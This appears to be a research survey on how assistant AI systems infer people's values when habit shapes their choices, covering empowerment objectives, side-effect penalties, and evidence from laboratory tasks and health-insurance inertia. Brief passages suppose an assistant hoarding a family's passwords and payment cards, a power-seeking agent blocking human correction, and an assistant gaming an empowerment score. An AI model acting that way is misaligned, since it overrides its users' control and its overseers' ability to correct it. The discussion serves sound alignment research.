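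Turner and colleagues also tested an existing penalty called attainable utility preservation, which reduces an agent's reward for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. They used two small grid-based worlds and 1,000 random rewards, each revealed halfway through a 20-step task. In a world where the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, agents with the penalty did better than those without it for 78% of the rewards. In a world where the agent could bump into a pedestrian, the figure was only 49%, and they couldn't explain the difference. They also didn't derive the penalty from their game, so their proof supports keeping options open more than it supports using this penalty to do so.

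A more serious limitation is that these methods protect the assistant's own options. In Turner and colleagues' game, the person can only communicate, so only the assistant's abilities matter. In a real household, an assistant could keep its options open by holding on to the family's passwords and payment cards. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent maximising its own power may prevent people from correcting it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes that side-effect methods protect the agent's options. It instead constrains harm to the other party first, then lets the agent pursue its own objective within that constraint.

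*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argued that these penalties apply only to simple environments, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents by replacing its value calculations with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller models.

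### Empowering the person

A designer can protect the person's options more directly by measuring their influence over what happens. One such measure, empowerment, uses only the mutual information between someone's actions and future states, meaning how much their actions help to predict what happens later. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) discusses empowerment alongside Turner and colleagues' measure of power, which requires a set of possible goals.

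Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants to maximise

expected Σ γ^t · I( a_H ; s⁺ | s_t )

where I is mutual information, a_H is the person's current action, s_t is the current state and s⁺ is a later state. They call this effective empowerment, because they calculate it from how the person actually behaves. It is zero if the future would be the same whatever the person did.

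One theorem establishes that a multiple of the square root of effective empowerment is a lower bound on the person's average reward. It assumes that the person is a Boltzmann chooser, every state is reachable, and the assistant looks far enough ahead. The average covers possible rewards spread uniformly across states, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything for one person with particular tastes.

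In the cooking video game Overcooked, their assistant scored 91 with a simulated human player in a cramped kitchen, against 39 for an assistant that inferred rewards. It also scored higher in two other kitchens. However, an assistant that moved at random scored 69 in the cramped kitchen and about the same as reward inference in the other two, so the comparison is weak evidence against reward inference done well.

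Habit affects this objective even though it contains no default policy. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of two agents in locked rooms, and assigns more effective empowerment to the one with a key, even if that agent chooses not to leave. But under the formula above, the key adds nothing if its owner never uses it. Each morning's choice can add at most 0.33 to the sum for a commuter who drives 90% of the time and cycles 10%, but up to 0.69 for one who decides between the two by tossing a coin. The measure counts a strong habit as a lack of influence, so an assistant could raise the score by making the person less predictable without giving them any new options.

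Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained it to write code as long as a language model could predict the next stretch, then stop so that the programmer could make the next decision. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a baseline assistant 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. This design uses habit differently from a KL penalty, because the assistant takes over the routine work and leaves the unusual choices to the person. The habits are those of a population, since the predictions come from a general language model.

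Empowerment can also conflict with what people want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options might discourage them from having the child. A state-level penalty has a similar problem, since a new baby changes almost everything about a household's usual situation.

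In a shared household, the designer must also decide whose empowerment counts, because helping one person can disempower another, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* points out. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes an objective that aggregates power fairly across people and over time. It also criticises earlier work on empowerment for ignoring people's limited rationality and whether they attain their goals.

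## Whether the pull of habit is a cost, a mistake or an unstated preference

The human model separates what a person values from the habits that hold them back. But the person may also value familiarity, and the model can produce exactly the same choice probabilities whether they do or not. An assistant that drops the penalty for departing from habit would help a person whose habits hold them back, but harm one who values familiarity.

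### One pattern of choices, two descriptions

Take the formula for the person's behaviour, π0(a)·exp(R(a)/β)/Z, and move the default policy inside the exponential:

π_H(a) ∝ exp( [ R(a) + β·ln π0(a) ] / β )

This also describes a person with a uniform default and a reward of R + β·ln π0. That person has no habits in the model's sense, but they like familiar actions, dislike unfamiliar ones, and take every action exactly as often as the habitual person with reward R.

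In the weekly shop, where β is 1, the two descriptions give these rewards:

| Action | How often the person chooses it | Reward if habit is only a limit | Reward if habit is a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual basket | 57.0% | 1 | 0.78 |
| Cheaper substitutes | 36.8% | 2 | 0.34 |
| New supplier | 5.2% | 3 | −1.62 |
| Annual contract | 1.1% | 6 | −3.21 |

The rankings are opposites. An assistant that optimises reward alone signs the contract if it treats habit as a limit, but orders the usual basket every week if it treats habit as a preference. The instruction "optimise the inferred reward" is therefore incomplete until someone decides whether habit is a limit or a preference.

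How habit is described matters unless the assistant imitates the person. At κ = 2, the assistant signs the contract 44.5% of the time if habit is described as a limit and 0.02% of the time if it is described as a preference.

The equivalence also holds for tasks with many steps. In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) proved that replacing one default policy, π0, with another, π1, leaves the best policy unchanged if you add β·ln(π0/π1) to the reward at each step. The added term doesn't depend on how the world responds to actions. So if the default policy and β stay the same, the two descriptions still make identical predictions when trains get faster or shops close.

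### Why more behaviour doesn't settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result. It splits a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

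The same thing happens in the KL model if nobody knows the default policy. The commuter in the earlier example cycles on 45% of mornings. That record perfectly fits the claim that driving is worth 5 more to them than cycling, provided that habit alone would have them cycling on about 99% of mornings. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves the equivalent for comparisons between pairs of options, the kind of data developers often use to train reward models. Any proposed reward fits the data under some set of default tendencies.

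Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails too. Two of the simplest are that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, and that they want to do exactly what they do. Reversing the sign of the reward, so that the person reliably pursues the opposite of what they want, is about as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that a realistic account needs far more detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They conclude that reward inference needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people value or what counts as rational that observation can't supply.

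Researchers have worked out which assumptions are enough to determine a reward, but most of this work starts from a uniform default. It addresses a different ambiguity, whether an action is worthwhile in itself or for where it leads. A commuter who walks to a distant station might like the walk or the train. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that observing a single expert leaves one free number in the reward for every state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that observing the person in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. For example, if the trains stop running and the commuter still walks to the station, they like the walk.

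Varying the environment doesn't separate habit from preference, though. For a person with fixed habits, this method would recover R + β·ln π0, because that is the reward that explains the person's behaviour in every environment when the default is assumed to be uniform.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey other assumptions that economists and AI researchers use. One is that the reward of a particular action is already known in every state. They warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. A reward equal to the logarithm of the person's choice probabilities always fits perfectly, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also proves, so a good fit is no evidence that an assistant has found what someone values.

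Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on a few listed features, such as price and travel time. This helps separate habit from reward. If two trains match on every listed feature and the commuter nearly always takes one, the model attributes the difference to habit. But it also does so if the commuter is avoiding the other train because it is always crowded, and crowding isn't a listed feature.

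An assistant that makes weaker assumptions about a person can infer less from their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to act well. If we know only that their average shortfall from the best policy shrinks toward zero, their behaviour in general reveals only which action they prefer in each state. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann choice can estimate the whole reward function, with an accuracy that depends on how often the person visits each state. But a perfect Boltzmann chooser has to know the exact value of every action, and someone who hasn't looked at a timetable for years probably doesn't.

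An experiment that changed how strongly habit influences the person could help. Suppose β is 1 for the commuter who cycles on 45% of mornings, and a quieter schedule halves it. If habit is only a limit, they will cycle on 86% of mornings. If their behaviour already reflected a liking for the familiar, the figure will fall to 40%, because they will act more consistently on a slight preference for driving. The result can distinguish these explanations only if the quieter schedule changed β without changing the commuter's values or default policy, which is again an assumption about their psychology.

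Response times may also provide evidence. Xing analysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. So a commuter who hesitates may see the options as nearly equal. However, a fast choice of the usual train could come from a strong preference or from not thinking at all, and findings about judging angles may not apply to choices about how to live.

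### Four readings of one commute

Suppose a commuter takes the slow train every day and has never tried a faster one that leaves from the same station and costs the same. From their other choices, the assistant infers that the time saved is worth 2 a day. With β at 1 and a default probability of 0.0001 for the fast train, the modelled commuter would take it about once in 1,350 working days, which is more than five years, so it isn't surprising that they have never taken it. Whether the assistant should book the fast train depends on why the default probability is so low.

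The commuter may never have compared the timetables because comparing them takes effort. On this reading, the penalty measures the effort of deliberating, and Xing derives a similar choice rule for a person who must spend effort to learn about their options. Rawat and Rust mention this interpretation because economists otherwise have little reason to think people care how random their own behaviour is. They add that it describes a one-off decision, and that repeated decisions need a model of how someone's beliefs change. An assistant can compare timetables with almost no effort, so it should drop the penalty and book the fast train. But the default in Xing's derivation depends on what the person believed about the options before looking, so the assistant can safely ignore that default only if it has better information than the person had.

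The commuter may instead have arranged their life around the slow train. Switching would mean getting up at a different time, finding a new place to sit and changing when they drop off their child. The commuter would have to make these adjustments even if the assistant made the decision, so the assistant should keep a penalty but apply it to outcomes, such as when the commuter leaves home, rather than to its own actions.

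An adjustment cost also differs from a KL penalty in that it is incurred only once. A commuter who takes the fast train every day incurs a KL penalty of 9.21 each morning, far more than the 2 gained, and an assistant that kept this penalty in full would hardly ever book the train. If the 9.21 were instead a one-time adjustment cost, the gains would exceed it by the fifth morning. A designer who treats the pull of habit as an adjustment cost therefore needs a switching cost, or a default policy that updates once the person has changed their routine.

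Third, the habit may reflect something the inferred reward misses. Perhaps the fast train is often cancelled, or the commuter likes having time to read. They may have worked this out years ago and forgotten the reason. Dropping the penalty then throws away evidence, though how much depends on where the habit came from. Suppose the assistant starts with a 30% suspicion that the fast train has some drawback for this commuter. If there was an 80% chance that they would have found and adopted the fast train when they moved to the area if it had no drawback, the fact that they never take it raises the suspicion to 68%. If the line opened last year and they haven't looked at it, the suspicion should stay at 30%. The default probability could be 0.0001 in both cases, so the assistant can't use it to decide which calculation applies.

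Finally, the commuter may stick with the slow train out of a bias toward whatever they already do, even though they know about the alternative and would gain from it. Keeping the penalty then preserves the mistake. This reading leads to the same booking as the effort reading, but the two differ if the assistant has to ask the commuter questions before deciding. Answering them might not be worth the trouble if deliberating takes real effort, but if inertia is simply an error, there is no such effort to weigh against the benefit.

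Some simple tests could help distinguish these explanations. If effort was the obstacle, telling the commuter about the fast train should be enough. If the obstacle was the difficulty of adjusting, the commuter should keep taking the fast train after someone else has handled the new arrangements for a fortnight. A commuter with an unstated reason will probably go back to the slow train, and may be able to say why. One who is biased might agree that the fast train is better and still not take it. Studies of habits and default options give some evidence of how often each explanation applies to real people.

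More than one reading can be true at once, and the right action then depends on the proportions. Let f be the fraction of habit's pull that reflects something the person values. For the commuter, the fast train's advantage becomes 2 − 9.21f, so an assistant with no penalty of its own should leave them on the slow train if f is above about 22%. In the weekly shop, it should sign the contract if f is below 53%, buy cheaper substitutes if f is between 53% and 70%, and otherwise order the usual basket. Treating habit as partly a preference can therefore lead to an action, here buying substitutes, that neither extreme recommends.

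Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as optimism and short-sightedness and tried to infer their rewards. If the learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, its estimate could end up worse than its starting assumptions. With the right model of the bias, though, it could often infer more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, because some biases make people with different rewards behave more differently. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise. This suggests that it is worth finding out whether habit is a cost, a mistake or a preference, even if its exact strength remains unknown. But habit wasn't among the biases they simulated, and they used simulations partly because nobody has direct access to real people's reward functions.

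### The dispute over purified preferences

Economists have long argued about a similar problem. Welfare economists usually judge how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer, and infer their preferences from their choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment that shows why this is difficult. Students who were given a coffee mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12, even though both groups could leave with exactly the same things.

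The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed relying only on preferences that survive changes in such details, which they call ancillary conditions. If the commuter picks the fast train wherever it appears in an app's list, we can say that they prefer it, but if their choice depends on the order of the list, we can't say which train they prefer. This approach avoids guessing which choice was the mistake, but it gives an assistant no guidance where habit matters most. Someone also has to decide which details are irrelevant. The order of a list seems safe to ignore, but the commuter's habit of taking a particular train could be an accident of history or reflect years of experience.

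A more ambitious approach is to reconstruct what the person would have preferred without any distortions, which Infante and colleagues call preference purification, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. People's choices vary with details that have no bearing on their interests.
2. When their choices conflict in this way, some of them are mistakes.
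3. There is something the person would have chosen with full attention, information, reasoning ability and self-control.
4. Giving them that makes them better off by their own standards.

Infante and colleagues accept that choices vary in this way. They object that a conflict between choices doesn't show which one was wrong, or that a correct one exists. The mug experiment seems to involve some irrationality, but it doesn't show that $7.12 was too high or that $3.12 was too low. In another experiment, workers chose a snack for the following week, and those who chose late in the afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a chocolate bar rather than an apple. The time of day is a poor reason for choosing differently, but that doesn't make either snack the rational choice.

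They argue that the claim about what an undistorted person would choose assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which is the part psychologists study. Economists simply assume the agent and its preferences. If we read the KL model of a person literally, it has the same structure, with R as the inner agent's preferences and the penalty as the shell. An assistant that optimises R alone would then be working for an inner agent that may not exist.

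This criticism is aimed partly at the economists and lawyers who recommend "nudges", which steer people by changing how options are presented without removing any. Sunstein and Thaler, the best-known advocates, discuss a cafeteria where customers choose whatever is displayed most prominently. They say that these customers have no true preferences before they see the display, but also that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgement. Infante and colleagues ask how a planner could reconstruct those judgements when people's choices don't always reveal them.

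Hausman's main reply was that purification doesn't need an inner agent. If someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each one, those attitudes support the conclusion that she would be better off choosing fruit. We don't have to assume a hidden rational mechanism to reach it. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they had attacked, but they still argued that examples like this only make sense if one assumes an inner agent.

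Another defence defines purified preferences as those the person would have if their beliefs, intentions and preferences were consistent. This standard doesn't require any particular mental process, so it answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't always determine what to do. The students could become consistent by valuing the mug at $3.12 in both situations, at $7.12 in both, or somewhere in between.

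Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial. Energy companies sometimes sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Price ranks these tariffs objectively, however the customer sees them. The commute resembles this case if the trains differ only in speed. It is more like the mug if they also differ in crowding, views or the time they leave for reading. An assistant has a good case for overriding habit in the first situation, but in the second there may be no objective ranking for it to find. It could instead compare the two trains for the commuter and let them choose.

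*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is similarly cautious about AI systems trained on human preferences. It says that such training can produce useful policies, but that optimising a learned reward does not count as measuring welfare unless there is a justified account of how the reward relates to the person.

### Whether the person's own verdict can settle it

An assistant could describe both trains to the commuter, let them try each for a fortnight and ask which they would rather take. If they say they should have switched years ago, and say the same a month later, it would be odd to insist that taking the slow train reflected an unstated preference. If they say they missed their reading time, the assistant has learned of a preference that its reward model omitted. Either answer provides the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary.

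Asking the person works less well when the answer depends on how the question is asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. In one study, people gave different answers about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An assistant that frames the question and supplies the arguments could therefore produce the endorsement it sought. The philosophical ideal is reflective equilibrium, in which someone adjusts their judgements and principles until the two agree, but Armstrong and Mindermann regard it as too loosely defined to settle the matter.

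Habit can also influence the commuter's verdict. After a fortnight, taking the fast train is becoming a habit. They might approve of it now, but they might also have approved of the slow train if the trial had never happened. If people endorse whatever they currently do, their answer on reflection reflects their new habit and is weak evidence of which train was better for them. A commuter who has switched between the trains a few times is a better judge, as long as they haven't come to depend on either.

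When people reflect on a habit, they may also overlook past experience that shaped it. Someone who avoids a fast train because of several bad journeys they no longer remember might sincerely agree that they have no reason to avoid it. The assistant should give that agreement less weight if the habit grew out of long experience of both options than if it began before the fast train existed.

The annual contract is harder still, because it is binding and the person can't try it for a fortnight. They can only predict how they would feel about it, and they have no more experience of living under such a contract than the assistant has.

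## What studies of habits and default options show

The commuter who never tries the fast train could be saving effort, avoiding disruption, acting on a forgotten reason or stuck, and the right response from an assistant depends on which of these is true. Psychologists have tried to tell these explanations apart by creating small habits in the laboratory and then changing how hard or how worthwhile it is to think. Economists have tried to do so by studying people who keep the same health plan year after year, even when a better one is available.

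### Habits formed in the laboratory

Psychologists use a version of the KL model called policy compression, in which the default policy is the person's average behaviour across all situations. The average KL divergence from this default, known as policy complexity, measures how much the person's choices depend on the situation. A commuter who drives on 90% of wet mornings and 90% of dry ones has a policy complexity of zero. If half of all mornings are wet, a commuter who always drives when it's wet and cycles when it's dry has a complexity of 0.69.

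Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested the model on 200 people online. The participants learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three images, and earned more for correct presses. In one task, two of the images shared a correct key, so pressing that key became a habit. When participants had one second to respond instead of two, their policies became simpler and they earned less. They also pressed the shared key more often for the third image, where a different key paid better.

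Under time pressure, only the habitual mistake became more frequent, as the model predicts if time pressure raises β. This helps to separate habit from preference. If the participants had no default but simply liked the common key, time pressure would have made all their choices more random, and they would also have pressed the less common wrong key more often for the first two images.

In another task, either of two keys was always rewarded for two of the images, and one of these keys also worked for the third. Participants favoured the key that worked for all three, although plain Boltzmann choice predicts an even split. Lai and Gershman also reanalysed data from 40 people who had learned image sets of different sizes. The pull toward common keys grew slightly but unevenly as people had more images to remember.

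People also rely more on habit when thinking takes up valuable time. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects*, gave 198 people three-minute blocks of a similar task, with gaps of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds between trials. If a response takes 0.6 seconds and feedback takes 0.3, an extra 0.2 seconds of thought lengthens a trial by 22% with no gap, but by only 7% with a two-second gap. With longer gaps, participants responded more slowly and matched their keys to the images more closely. They also showed less perseveration, the repetition of a common action regardless of the situation.

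In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) gave 75 participants seven keys to choose from and a time limit of 2, 1 or 0.5 seconds. A "safety" key paid a small reward for every image. With less time, participants used fewer different keys and pressed the safety key more often. Grau-Moya and Braun had predicted something similar in theory. In their simulations, a decision-maker with few resources develops a default policy concentrated on the few actions that do well on average, while one with more resources spreads its default over the best actions for each situation.

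Lai and Gershman couldn't tell whether their participants had reached a fixed limit or had chosen how much effort to make. *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025) provides evidence that choice plays a part. In one of its four experiments, 119 people could win either 2.5 cents or 0.025 cents for pressing the correct key. Every trial lasted 1.5 seconds, so answering quickly saved no time. Participants matched their keys to the images more closely when the prize was larger, which a fixed limit on its own wouldn't explain. Even with the larger prize, their choices depended on the image less than they would have if thinking took no effort.

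Participants could earn less than one cent in total from the low-stakes block, so someone who cared only about money and found thinking even slightly unpleasant should have made no effort. Participants did make an effort, and to fit their model, the researchers assumed that a correct answer in that block felt 75% as rewarding as one in the high-stakes block. They had to guess what participants valued even in a laboratory where they set the payments.

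Their results also cast doubt on using a single β, which implies that mental cost is proportional to policy complexity. In all four experiments, a cost that rose faster than complexity fitted better, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. If β rises as people tailor their choices more closely to the situation, an assistant that uses one value will underestimate how much they care about the outcome when they have made the most effort.

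### What hesitation can reveal

Response times rose with policy complexity in all of Lai and Gershman's tasks, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) extends this idea to sequences of choices. Its simulated agent learns a default by keeping a running average of its own actions. The agent's reaction time in each situation is a fixed delay plus a multiple of the KL divergence from that default.

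Wu and Sims ran the agent in two simple grid worlds, a frozen lake with holes and a path along a cliff. Stronger penalties made it faster overall, but it still slowed down near the holes and the cliff, where a mistake had worse consequences. The model therefore predicts where in a sequence a person should hesitate and how long they should take on average. However, Wu and Sims published this work in September 2026 without fitting the model to human data, and they set the constants in the reaction-time formula arbitrarily.

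A slow response may mean that someone is overriding a habit. But in Xing's experiment on judging angles, people took longest when the two options were equally close to the target, which suggests that a close choice can also slow people down. Lai and Gershman's model of response times includes both effects. So if a commuter pauses before booking the usual train, an assistant can't tell from the pause alone whether the commuter is nearly indifferent or is resisting a habit.

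### Whether the cost would disappear with help

The time limits, gaps and prizes all changed how strongly habit influenced people, while the best key for each image stayed the same. The most likely explanation is the time and effort needed to work out the answer. An assistant that did this work should remove most of that burden, so these findings support dropping the penalty when effort is all that keeps a habit going. None of the experiments tested this by giving participants a helper.

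The experiments also left out most of what could make a habit worth keeping. The experimenters assigned the keys at random, participants had used them only briefly, and changing keys didn't disrupt anything else in participants' lives. The results show that the effort of processing information can alone produce habitual behaviour, but not how much of someone's ten-year commuting habit comes from that effort.

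### Renewing the same health plan

Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied decisions with much larger stakes, the health insurance choices of employees at a large firm that made a major change to the insurance it offered. Handel fitted a model of their choices that also accounted for their health risks and attitudes to risk. An LSE summary of the research, *nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), puts the effect of inertia at $2,032. The estimate doesn't separate inattention from the cost of switching, so an assistant couldn't use it alone to decide whether to override an employee's inertia.

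Handel then simulated the effect of reducing inertia by 75%, for example through better information. Individual employees made better choices, but consumers as a group ended up worse off because of adverse selection. This happens when people who expect high medical bills gather in generous plans while healthier people leave for cheaper ones. The generous plans become more expensive, which drives out more healthy people. Inertia had slowed this process by keeping some healthy people in the generous plans.

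Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky reached the opposite conclusion about welfare in *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*. In their model of California's public insurance exchange, where four firms dominate, removing inertia again made adverse selection worse, but it also made insurers compete harder for customers. Average premiums fell by 13.2% and welfare rose by $902 per person a year. The gains were much smaller in simulated markets without dominant firms or without California's risk adjustment system, which is meant to limit adverse selection.

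So the effect of removing inertia depends on the market, even if every individual would benefit from switching. An assistant that helps one family can ignore this because one family's choice hardly affects premiums, but the developer of an assistant that millions of people use has to consider it. Handel's result is still no evidence that employees preferred their old plans or that their inertia should be treated as a preference.

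### Separating real costs from inattention

Making everyone choose is one way to separate these causes. If an employer cancels automatic renewal, employees have to fill in a form whether they stay or switch, so neither inattention nor paperwork favours the old plan. People who switch only when they have to choose were probably held back by inattention or paperwork. Those who choose the old plan again may want to keep their doctors or think it is the best plan.

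However, people who are required to choose can still choose out of habit. Lai and Gershman's participants had to press a key on every trial, and they pressed the habitual one more often when they had less time. An employee who faces a long list of plans an hour before the deadline may tick the familiar name to save effort, and it would be a mistake to count this as a considered preference.

Another method compares existing customers with new ones, who have no old plan to keep. Suppose 30% of new customers choose a plan that 80% of existing customers keep. Inertia could explain some of the 50-point gap, but the existing customers once chose this plan, presumably because it suited them, so more than 30% of them would probably choose it again even without inertia. They also know how well the plan handles claims, while new customers have to guess. The comparison works best when the two groups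 have similar needs and information, but even then it doesn't separate the effects of inattention, paperwork and the wish to keep a doctor.

Drake, Ryan and Dowd, in *Sources of Inertia in the Individual Health Insurance Market*, went further in separating these causes. They used the California exchange's enrolment records for 2014 to 2018, which cover about 5.3 million households after exclusions. About 83% of returning households stayed in their default plan, usually the one they had the year before. On average, the newest customers had the cheapest plans. This fits a gradual loss of attention to price, although longer-standing customers may also differ in other ways.

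Drake and colleagues measured inattention in two ways:

- They compared responses to different price changes. Someone who isn't looking at other plans can't respond when a rival gets cheaper, but may notice when their own premium rises. This method assumes that a change in the premium of someone's own plan affects their choice only by getting their attention.
- They used records of whether each household had actively selected a plan on the website or let the old one renew. This method counts active selection as attention, so it misclassifies anyone who compared every plan, decided to stay and let the renewal go through.

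The two methods rely on different assumptions but gave similar results.

A California rule helped to show whether households kept their health plans to avoid paperwork or to keep their doctors. Insurers must offer a plan at each of five levels of coverage for every network of doctors. A household can switch to any of four other plans and keep its doctors, but it still has to go through the switching process. If households that were paying attention avoided even these plans, loyalty to their doctors couldn't be the reason.

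In the resulting model, removing both inattention and the hassle of switching reduced the share of returning households that kept their plan from 81% to roughly a quarter. Removing either one alone reduced it by about 20 percentage points. A reminder alone would have a limited effect, because people who read it would still face the paperwork. An assistant could deal with both problems by comparing the plans and completing the switch. Drake and colleagues estimated that inattention and hassle cost returning households about $1,790 each in 2018, mostly because of inattention. The wish to keep the same doctors had little influence.

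These results are the strongest support here for an assistant that drops the penalty, but the hassle category includes all the remaining time and psychological burdens of changing plans. An assistant can fill in a form, but the category could also include anxiety about dealing with an unfamiliar insurer, which the household might still feel after the assistant had done all the work. The estimate also leaves out the cost of any policy to reduce inertia, and any change in insurers' behaviour.

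### When the same behaviour supports opposite defaults

Lai and Gershman mention automatic enrolment in retirement savings plans as a policy that uses people's tendency to stick with what they have. The best default contribution for such a plan depends on whether opting out is a real burden.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees. Saving 5% of their pay would be best for 70 of them, and saving 10% would be best for the other 30. An employee who saves at the wrong one of these rates loses $200 in total, and one who saves nothing loses $1,000. All the employees behave as if switching away from the default costs them $300.

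If the default is 5%, nobody changes it, because the most anyone could gain is $200, less than the $300 that switching appears to cost. The 30 employees who should save more lose $6,000 in total. If the default is zero, everyone changes it and picks the right rate. If the $300 reflects real time and trouble, this costs the employees $30,000, so the 5% default is much better. But if they were putting off a task that costs them $10 of effort, the total is $1,000 and the zero default is better. The two defaults do equally well if the real cost is $60, or 20% of what the employees' behaviour suggests.

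The firm can't tell which case it is in from a record of who opts out, because the employees behave the same way in both. An assistant has the same problem when it decides whether to renew a household's policy or ask the household to choose.

### One answer for all habits

The balance of causes also varies by activity. The key-pressing tasks excluded adjustment costs by design, while the California study found that both inattention and hassle mattered. Its result about doctors is an average and may not apply to someone in the middle of treatment, for whom changing doctors could be serious. A commute or a weekly dinner with friends involves other people's routines, and neither group of studies measured the harm of disturbing them.

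People also differ in how closely their choices follow the situation, and these differences carry over only partly between activities. Lai and Gershman measured this as policy complexity in three very similar tasks and found correlations between tasks of 0.43 to 0.57. A person's policy complexity in one task could therefore account for at most a third of the variation in another.

The evidence doesn't support giving an assistant one rule for every habit. When a household's health plan comes up for renewal in a market like California's, the assistant has good reason to discount the household's inertia and compare plans on their merits, while checking whether anyone needs to keep a particular doctor. It would need separate evidence to treat the household's commute or social life the same way.

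## The case for optimising the inferred reward alone

When a household's health plan comes up for renewal, an assistant that compares the plans and picks the best one seems more useful than one that is reluctant to leave the old plan. The case for giving an assistant no penalty of its own generalises from examples like this:

1. The KL penalty in the human model describes the person's limits, such as the effort of comparing options, and not anything they value.
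2. The assistant doesn't share those limits.
3. The inferred reward is a good enough estimate of the true reward.
4. The assistant should therefore choose whatever maximises the inferred reward.

The Californian evidence makes the claim about limits plausible for health plans, though not for every habit. Even if the assistant is free of the person's limits, the person still has them. Suppose the assistant finds a better food supplier that only delivers on Thursday evenings, when the person is usually out. The assistant can compare suppliers without effort, but the person may still go out and miss the delivery. The assistant therefore has to predict the person's habits even if it has no habits of its own.

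### Inferring with the default, then dropping it

A designer can include the regulariser in the human model, in the assistant's objective, in both or in neither. In the human model, it explains why people seldom do some of the things they would value. In the assistant's objective, it penalises the assistant for doing those things. In the weekly shop, with α at 1 wherever the assistant has a penalty, the four designs behave as follows.

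| Default policy used to infer the reward? | Penalty in the assistant's objective? | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Signs the annual contract |
| Yes | Yes | Copies the person's mixture, with the usual basket at 57% |
| No | No | Orders the usual basket every week |
| No | Yes | Orders the usual basket 87% of the time and substitutes 13% |

If a designer tried to build an assistant without habits by leaving habit out altogether, the assistant would mistake the person's habits for preferences. Leaving the default out of the inference but keeping the penalty is worse, because it counts habit twice and makes the assistant more habitual than the person. The argument above supports the design in the first row, which uses the default to work out what the person values and then ignores the default when acting.

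Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, applied the same principle to a different limit, mistaken beliefs about how the world works. Someone steering a simulated spacecraft may underestimate its inertia and overshoot. An assistant that assumes they understand the controls will misread where they want to go. Reddy and colleagues observed users on tasks with known goals and inferred what they believed about the controls. On a new task, their assistant used these beliefs to infer where the user was trying to go, then took the action that would lead there. In a test with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

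Nobody values misjudging inertia, so once an assistant has inferred a person's goal, it can safely pursue that goal without repeating the error. It is less clear that the assistant can safely disregard the person's habits. The method also needed training tasks with known goals, because many different sets of beliefs could explain the same actions. A household assistant would likewise need some past choices for which it already knew what the person wanted.

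### How much the human model matters

Chan and colleagues showed, by simulating biased people, that a person's limits can make their values easier to infer. They give the example of a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges in much the same way however much they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed goes off the road to overtake the car in front, while one who cares less merges normally. In the simulation, which had four possible rewards, watching the most short-sighted driver removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about which reward was correct, while watching the most far-sighted one removed less than 1%.

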